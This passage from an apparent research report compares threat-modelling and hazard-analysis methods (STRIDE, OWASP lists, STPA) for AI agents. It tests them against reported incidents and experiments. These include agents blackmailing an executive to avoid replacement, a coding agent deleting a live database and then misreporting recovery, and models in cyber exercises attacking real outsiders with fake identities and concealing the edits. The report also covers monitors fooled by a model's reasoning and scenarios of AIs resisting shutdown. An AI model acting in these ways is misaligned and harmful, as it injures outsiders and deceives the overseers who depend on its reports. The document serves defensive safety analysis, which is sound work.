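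The chance of harm is the chance that the assistant tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. If it would succeed at most 1% of the time, the chance of harm is at most 1%, even if the assistant is certain to try. But that 1% has to cover all its attempts together. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the assistant makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company should therefore test the control against an agent that keeps trying, and limit or report repeated failures.

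In MATRA, the analyst could do the same by rating the first objective as high in every scenario, without having to show that the agent had a credible motive. Each scenario's rating would then depend on the second objective, which is about access and controls that the company can inspect.

A tree with a harm at its root can still depend on attackers, as Nagaraja and Bahsi's trees for the healthcare assistant do. To show a component with its own goals, the analyst also has to keep attackers out of the intermediate steps, or at least include an alternative without one. STPA, a form of hazard analysis, also starts from losses instead of attackers.

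Leaving out motives can also lead analysts to miss or dismiss threats. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a system that prevents aircraft from colliding with the ground. An analyst who considers only what could go wrong might overlook several planes crashing into neighbouring buildings at almost the same time, or dismiss it as extremely unlikely. The event becomes plausible once the analyst includes terrorists who want to destroy symbols of economic power. Motives help analysts see which failures might occur together, but a tree with "any other reason" in it does not.

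As with any attack tree, the choice of root also limits which threats the analyst can find. If the assistant found that it could close requests faster by promising refunds the company doesn't offer, that threat would not belong in a tree whose root is leaked, altered or unavailable data.

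## Incidents and tests in which an agent was the source of harm

Agents have already done some of the things that these notations make hard to show. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough check of whether the STRIDE lookup table or OWASP's lists would have prompted an analyst to write the threat down beforehand. The check is fair only if the list is older than the event. OWASP published the 2025 edition of its list for language model applications in November 2024, before all five cases. It published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after the first three.

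### An email that steers an assistant

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An outsider could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could follow them and send confidential material to the outsider without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

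The threat here comes from the outsider, and the assistant is only the route. An analyst using STRIDE would check the assistant for elevation of privilege and information disclosure, which are the right categories. OWASP's list supplies the missing knowledge of prompt injection, which is its first entry. But Microsoft missed this route even though it had already built defences against prompt injection into Copilot.

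### A deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent he was trying out had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

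Nobody attacked the system, so the threat source is the agent, which acted by mistake. Deletion fits under tampering or denial of service for a data store. An analyst would have found this threat by asking what could delete the data instead of who might want to. OWASP's entry on excessive agency applies more directly, because it covers damaging actions regardless of why the model went wrong. It also points towards the control Replit later adopted.

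The agent's false statement about recovery could lead someone to give up on a backup that works. This threat is harder to classify. It isn't repudiation, because the agent admitted the deletion.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* experiments, Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested whether an agent would harm its own employer on purpose. They gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of invented companies. In the main scenario, the instructions gave the model a goal, such as advancing American competitiveness. The model then read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair, but nobody suggested that it blackmail the executive.

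Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Explicit instructions against such behavior lowered the rate but did not eliminate it.

The experiment is evidence that an agent could blackmail people at work, but these rates do not estimate how often that happens. The researchers put the motive and the means close together in a short set of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. They knew of no such case in real use. It is also uncertain whether the models believed the scenario. Unexpectedly, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 7% of the runs in which it stated that it was being tested.

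STRIDE has no category for coercion. Pistillo and colleagues, who want governments to treat AI models as insiders, classify blackmail as a potential leak, which would make it information disclosure in STRIDE. That category fits only if the agent carries out its threat, but the harm to the executive starts earlier, and the agent had permission to read everything it used. Excessive agency covers the case loosely. A longer OWASP list from February 2025 fits better because it has an entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviour.

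### Security exercises that reached real targets

The two most recent cases come from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a piece of secret data.

*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left that access open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records. The model had recognised that the company was real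 but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

An analyst working from the design would have drawn a diagram with no connection to the internet. That diagram could have matched the design but been wrong about the system that ran. Without a data flow to the internet, the analyst would have had nothing there to pair with STRIDE's threat categories, and assuming a closed network would have ruled out any threat to outsiders.

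The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that such actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%).

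In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI protected its own systems by running the agents in virtual machines isolated from the rest of its infrastructure, and no agent tried to break out. The people at risk were outside that infrastructure, and a diagram would probably have shown them, if at all, as one external entity labelled "internet". The table lists only spoofing and repudiation for an external entity, which doesn't prompt an analyst to ask what the agent might do to one.

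The same event is an ordinary threat to the open-source project. A contributor is an external entity who may be using a false identity, and the code is a data store that someone may tamper with. The project's analyst would list both threats even without knowing that a contributor might be an AI agent. STRIDE works for the project because the agent is an outsider to it, but works badly for the organisation that runs the agent.

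One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This created a data flow through a public website between supposedly separate runs. A diagram of a single run would not show this flow, and MAESTRO's lists would not have helped find it because they omit agents that secretly cooperate.

### What the table and the lists would have prompted

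| Case | Threat source | STRIDE lookup table | OWASP list available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Outsider, through the agent's input | Right pairs, but the analyst must already know the attack | Yes: prompt injection |
| Replit | Agent, in error | Right pairs, if the analyst thinks beyond attackers | Yes: excessive agency |
| Blackmail experiments | Agent, protecting its goal or itself | No category for coercion | Loosely: misaligned and deceptive behaviour |
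| Anthropic's exercises | Agent, pursuing its task | No, because the design had no internet connection | Loosely: rogue agents |
| AISI's exercise | Agent, pursuing its task | No, because the victims were outside the system | Loosely: rogue agents |

The lists do better than STRIDE, but this result depends heavily on counting loose matches. OWASP's entry on rogue agents covers agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. Almost any harmful action an agent takes by itself would match that entry, so a match is weak evidence that an analyst would have foreseen fake identities and a pressured maintainer.

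The table assigns STRIDE's categories to attacks on parts of the system, but here the agent attacked people outside it. A generous scorer could again match the incident to three of the six categories, by counting the fake identities as spoofing, the malicious code as tampering, and the edited activity as close to repudiation. Matching on words can also mislead with OWASP's agent list. Its supply-chain entry is about compromised components that reach the agent, whereas the supply-chain attacks in both exercises were the agent's own attempts to compromise other people's software.

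One scorer judged these cases already knowing the outcomes, and a second scorer might change several of the verdicts. A stricter test would count an entry only if it leads to a control that would have prevented the harm. Prompt injection would fail that test for EchoLeak, because Microsoft already had controls against prompt injection. Excessive agency would probably pass it for Replit.

### Controls that the agents' behaviour undermined

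If an analyst at AISI had listed "the agent attacks people outside the exercise" as a threat, the easiest control would have been to instruct the agent not to. AISI had given no such instruction because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much such information would have helped. They edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on when it was about to submit the malicious code. The edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The researchers then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added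 a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition therefore helped a lot but did not work reliably. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions would normally be in the prompt rather than a summary, and that the model might have given them more weight there. Asking the agent beforehand whether it would consider an action harmful looks like a poor control, because six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

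Monitoring can also fail when a model wrongly concludes that its targets are not real. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by concluding, without good grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was one. Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents and found that those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted its reasoning that the targets were not real. Its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

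An analyst should therefore rate a control lower if it depends on the agent's own description of what it is doing. AISI similarly says that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within its boundaries. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the institute had tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations.

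### What other and later models did

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated exercises that tempted models to attack a third party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
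| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

For a threat model, the last column matters more than the low rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, mostly because it met obstacles or expected to meet them. The rate could be higher in a system where the same action is easier, or with a more capable model. The two zeros in the table could therefore justify quite different ratings.

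The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognised the test more often. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs included reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would on the real internet.

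Anthropic's replication of its own incident used a different set-up from AISI's simulation and gave less reassuring results for the same models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, compared with 1% or less in AISI's simulation. These rates depend heavily on the scenario, so neither set of figures should be used as a likelihood in a threat model.

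Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed cases. They did not test for blackmail or attacks on outsiders, so their finding doesn't contradict the other results.

### Threat models written before the incidents

The best way to guard against hindsight bias would be to compare a threat model written before deployment with the incidents that followed. No published study appears to have done this for a system with AI agents. Among studies of conventional systems, the New York City study came closest to making this comparison.

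AISI and Anthropic have described what they failed to expect. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it against people. This failure came more from an outdated assumption than from a missing category of threat, because AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

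Anthropic's account of its incidents points to a weakness in relying on lists of threats, because knowing the right category did not help the company find the situation in which it would matter. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and it had reported milder forms of both in earlier models. Its tests before release still gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published before AISI's incident, rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's later simulation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its reasoning and might otherwise have done so more often.

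In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a threat model that sets out specific pathways to harm. Researchers could make a proper comparison by giving raters those pathways and a mixture of real and invented incidents, without saying which were which. If the raters matched invented incidents to the pathways as often as real ones, the pathways would be too broad to count as predictions.

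The choice of incidents would still be a problem, because public incidents are not a random sample. Companies choose which incidents to disclose, and what they find depends on how they search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts it had overlooked. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a tiny rate, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. AISI's 10 runs in 122 give a rate of 8%, under conditions that made such behaviour unusually easy. The company with the email assistant can't use either figure to estimate how often its own agent would do something similar, and errors that nobody notices, such as a reply sent to the wrong accountant, may never be counted.

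## Hazard analysis, which needs no attacker

In four of those five cases, no outsider attacked the system. Safety engineers are used to this kind of harm, and some of their methods start from the harm and don't require an attacker. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control, whether or not any part broke.

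Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, describe two older methods that focus on broken parts. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, much as an attack tree works back from an attacker's goal. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst considers in turn how each component could fail and what would follow. Neither method fits the case of the email assistant that changed a customer's address to get past the filter very well, because every component was working. Leveson designed STPA to cover such cases as well.

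### The four steps, applied to one reply

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) explains STPA in four steps. First, the analyst lists losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people responsible for the system consider unacceptable, such as a stranger getting a customer's personal details. A hazard is a system state that could lead to a loss in unfavourable conditions, such as a reply containing the customer's records being on its way to someone the customer did not choose. An urgent email going unanswered could be another hazard.

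Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. For the email assistant, a manager is at the top, the assistant is in the middle, and the mail system and customer database are at the bottom. Control actions go down. The manager can change the assistant's instructions or permissions or shut it down, and the assistant can query the database, update an address or send a reply. Feedback goes up. The assistant receives records and error messages, and the manager receives reports of closed requests. The manager and the assistant are both controllers, so each has a control algorithm, which is how it selects actions, and a process model, which is its picture of what it controls.

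Third, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The table does this for "send reply".

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not reply to a customer who reports a stolen password |
| Given when harmful | The assistant sends a customer's records to a stranger's address |
| Wrong time or order | The assistant sends the records before an employee has confirmed a change of address |
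| Wrong duration | Does not apply, because sending a reply is a single event |

The six control actions and four types make 24 combinations to consider, close to the 23 pairs in the STRIDE analysis. But the analyst uses the STRIDE table to look for what could happen to the assistant, and STPA to look for when the assistant's own actions would do harm. The analyst doesn't need an attacker or a motive to fill in the second row.

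Fourth, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain how the hazard could arise. Carlucci and colleagues divide these into four classes.

| Class of scenario | How a customer's records could reach a stranger |
|---|---|
| The controller has correct feedback but acts unsafely | The filter correctly blocks the reply, and the assistant changes the address on file and resends it in order to close the request |
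| The feedback is wrong, late or missing | An employee mistyped the address on file, so the assistant has no sign that it is wrong |
| The controller gives the right command, but something prevents its proper execution | A fault in the mail system delivers the reply to another customer |
| The command arrives, but the controlled process responds unexpectedly | The customer's mailbox forwards the reply to a former colleague |

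The first class covers an agent acting on a goal its operators did not intend. The company wanted the assistant to close requests properly, but the assistant's control algorithm put closing them above protecting the records. The same behaviour can also appear one level up, in the manager's control of the assistant. If the manager leaves the assistant running in the mistaken belief that it shares the company's priorities, the flaw is in the manager's process model. If the manager forbids address changes and the assistant finds another way to deliver the reply, the scenario belongs in the fourth class, with the assistant as the controlled process.

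An analyst who misses the problem in one place therefore has other chances to find it. However, none of the four steps mentions unintended goals, so the analyst must already know that an AI agent could have them, just as an analyst using STRIDE must know about prompt injection.

### Three applications to AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote a table of prompts to help analysts with this last step. They went through each part of a simple control structure, in which people oversee a system containing an AI, to work out how the AI could cause those people to lose control. One entry describes an AI that resists shutdown because of instrumental goals, which are goals that help it achieve other goals. In another, the AI has goals its designers didn't intend and obeys only orders that don't interfere with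 them. The people in charge fail to stop it because they assume it has the intended goals.

One of the disobedient AIs in the table ignores an order because obeying would create a hazard, so forcing it to comply would make an accident more likely.

Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an invented AI agent that reads chats for an intelligence agency and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, the agent develops a goal of learning as much as it can, picks up misinformation and decides that a certain group is harmless. It then doesn't flag the group's messages and hides this from the people who check samples of its work. In another, training has made the agent value privacy so highly that it doesn't flag threats when doing so would identify someone.

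These scenarios are more specific than anything in the STRIDE table, but Barrett and colleagues wrote both the prompts and the example. They found their table straightforward to use and many of its rows applicable, which is weak evidence that it would help another analyst find more. They acknowledge that they did not compare it with another method, and they did not compare it with an independent analyst's results either. They also left out systems with several agents, systems in which an AI is the controller, and malicious people. For the email assistant, the table would therefore help with the manager's control over the assistant, but less with the assistant's control over its replies or with prompt injection.

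Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent at an imaginary frontier AI company, which they based on public documents from real companies. Their STPA has three controllers: a safety team, a software engineer and the agent itself. The controllers have seven control actions in total, and the researchers identified 22 unsafe versions of these actions. A language model then drafted about 250 loss scenarios, which the researchers checked, and a second instance of the model grouped them into 35 general scenarios.

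Two of the 35 closely match the changed address. In one, a controller's learned habit of finishing tasks outweighs a signal to stop. In the other, a controlled process works around a restriction. Carlucci and colleagues also highlight a shutdown command that comes too late. In their imaginary company, about 30 minutes pass before a person reviews a suspicious interaction. An email assistant sending two replies a minute could send 60 more in that time. The STRIDE table has no entry for a safeguard that works but arrives too late.

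The other two methods produced different kinds of findings. System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which checks published plans for gaps, showed that the plans named an official who could approve wider use of a model but none who could restrict it. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm. It suggested, for example, that reviewers who read an agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

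Carlucci and colleagues present the methods as complementary and do not score them against each other. They had no independent second team and no security method for comparison. They also had no access to a real company's operations, so they could not confirm that the hazards occur in practice.

Their choice of losses also narrows the analysis. All six are losses to the company, including lost revenue, damage to its reputation and loss of control over its code. If an agent attacked an outsider, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, the analysis would count only the harm to the company. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave harm to society for a separate analysis.

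The third application is the oldest and involves no agents. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They adapted STPA into a guideline called PHASE and drew three control diagrams for each system.

Rismani and colleagues found that where a component belongs in the diagram can depend on how people use that component. The sepsis program is an adviser if doctors may ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. The email assistant could also become a controller if employees stopped questioning the addresses it suggested. The researchers also added scenarios in which an AI gains new capabilities through retraining or wider use while the safeguards stay the same.

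Rismani did all three analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The co-authors reviewed the analyses. These checks can expose mistakes, but reviewers who start from a finished analysis may overlook the same things as its author. The study did not compare the results with those of another method or measure agreement between analysts, although it recommends comparing lists from several analysts.

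### Comparisons with other hazard analyses

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA, using 21 students in three groups of seven. The groups analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance, and each group used a different method for each system. They had two hours of training per method and up to two hours for each analysis. At the end of each analysis, they wrote a list of safety requirements.

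| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the figures in the first column recall, but they divided by the total number of requirements that all the methods produced, not by the number on an expert's list. The three figures add up to 100%, and would do so even if every group had missed the most serious hazard, so they measure relative yield, as the experiments with attack trees and misuse cases did. The 100% total also suggests that either no two methods produced the same requirement or the researchers counted a shared requirement once for each method that produced it.

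STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks when measured per hour of work. STPA produced 23% of the requirements per hour, FMEA 21% and fault trees 16%. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with more time. The differences in yield and time were statistically significant, but each method had only three group reports.

Other comparisons mostly favour STPA. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, a paper on autonomous ships, cites two studies that concluded STPA covers the most important hazards for such ships. It also cites a study of mobile robots, which rated STPA above bow-tie analysis but recommended using both, and a study of automatic car brakes, which found advantages and disadvantages in every method.

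### Whether analysts get the same results

In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and Hulme scored four methods against a benchmark analysis of an invented workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the best overall score. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA's result could be due to the analyst rather than the method. The spread among the STRIDE teams in Leuven shows how much results can differ between people using the same method.

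Human factors researchers have also asked people to apply STPA twice, to see whether their results were consistent and how well they matched a reference. STPA identified more risks than two other systems-based methods, but its reliability and accuracy were only weak to moderate, with no statistically significant difference between the methods. This tests reliability more directly than the student experiment did, and the results are less favorable to STPA. People whose own results vary between occasions are unlikely to agree closely with each other.

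*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) says little is known about the reliability of systems-based methods. It tests how much analysts agree when they use STAMP-CAST, which applies the theory behind STPA to past accidents. Predicting accidents with STPA leaves more room for disagreement, because analysts also have to decide which events to consider. No published study appears to have measured how much independent analysts agree when they apply STPA to the same AI agent.

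Combining several people's work may help. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested another systems-based method. Individual participants did poorly compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. The same could be true of STPA if its analysts miss different things.

As with lists of threats, measured agreement depends on how researchers match entries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared STPA analyses drafted by language models. An early version of the paper's tool reported complete disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. Matching entries by meaning instead of shared words later raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and safety constraints. A difference that large could also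 change the conclusion of a study of human analysts.

### Whether STPA finds what security methods miss

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that STRIDE and similar frameworks do not account for AI systems as autonomous threat actors. STPA avoids this problem, and the difficulty of fitting an agent into a list of threat sources, because it examines what the agent does. It would therefore plausibly help analysts find harmful actions by an agent that they would otherwise overlook.

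None of these studies compared STPA with STRIDE or attack trees on the same system, so the evidence does not yet establish that STPA finds threats the other two miss. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees, bow-ties and FMEA without testing them, because those methods trace accidents to failed components. That objection doesn't apply to an attack tree with a harm at its root and "any other reason" among its branches, since such a tree can include other causes. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius in which STPA identified causes that unstructured methods may miss, but this does not show an advantage over STRIDE, which is also structured.

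STPA also takes a lot of work. Carlucci and colleagues' study produced about 36 scenarios per control action. At that rate, the email assistant's six actions would produce more than 200. The students in Leuven missed most of a much shorter list, so an analyst facing 200 scenarios might well skip some. Gathering the information takes time too. For the insulin system, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months, and the analysis of the image generators required eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

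STPA does not rank the scenarios it produces. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applied STPA to a radiotherapy system, lists this among the method's limitations, along with its unfamiliarity and the time it takes. The team chose scenarios partly by how they related to the department's recent experience, and warned that these priorities would not apply to other hospitals. A company with 200 scenarios would need a separate risk assessment to rank them.

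Language models could reduce the labour. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates an entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and a language model must either describe an unsafe action or explain why none applies. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but the model also writes the control structure from which the tool generates the combinations, so an action missing from that structure gets no entries. Models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system.

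Human analysts have the same problem. If an analyst draws the email assistant with only its two everyday actions, querying the database and sending replies, the analysis omits "update an address". That removes 4 of the 24 combinations, including the one in which the assistant changes a correct address to a wrong one. The analyst might still notice that the address on file could be wrong, but would probably blame an employee's typing. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards, and consider this normal for qualitative methods. The diagram does let a reviewer see which actions the analyst considered.

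An agent that adapts to its controls makes the diagram less dependable, because it may use routes that nobody drew. In the OpenClaw case, an analyst could list every command that the agent sends through its read-only account and still miss that it could log in with the passwords in its workspace. An adaptive agent could also affect the feedback. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, an agent predicts which outputs people will check and behaves well only on those. STPA can record this as misleading feedback, but the analyst has to repeat the analysis whenever the company adds a check that the agent might learn to predict.

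Barrett and colleagues respond that STPA already deals with people, who can also deceive those in charge, and with organisations that are collectively more capable than the executives running them. They accept that AI may differ in speed and in the scale on which it can deceive, but their comparison is a reasonable argument for trying STPA on agents. FRAM has a more serious limitation because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, as Carlucci and colleagues explain. An agent that deliberately evades its monitors would violate that assumption.

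An analyst can make STPA more robust by listing control actions from the agent's permissions instead of its job description. The diagram would then include "update an address" because the assistant has permission to write to the customer database, even if nobody expected it to use that permission. The list would still omit access that the company does not know it has given. Barrett and colleagues consider the possibility that no effective control structure exists for a very advanced AI, and suggest that trying to draw one could help designers realise that they should not build the system.
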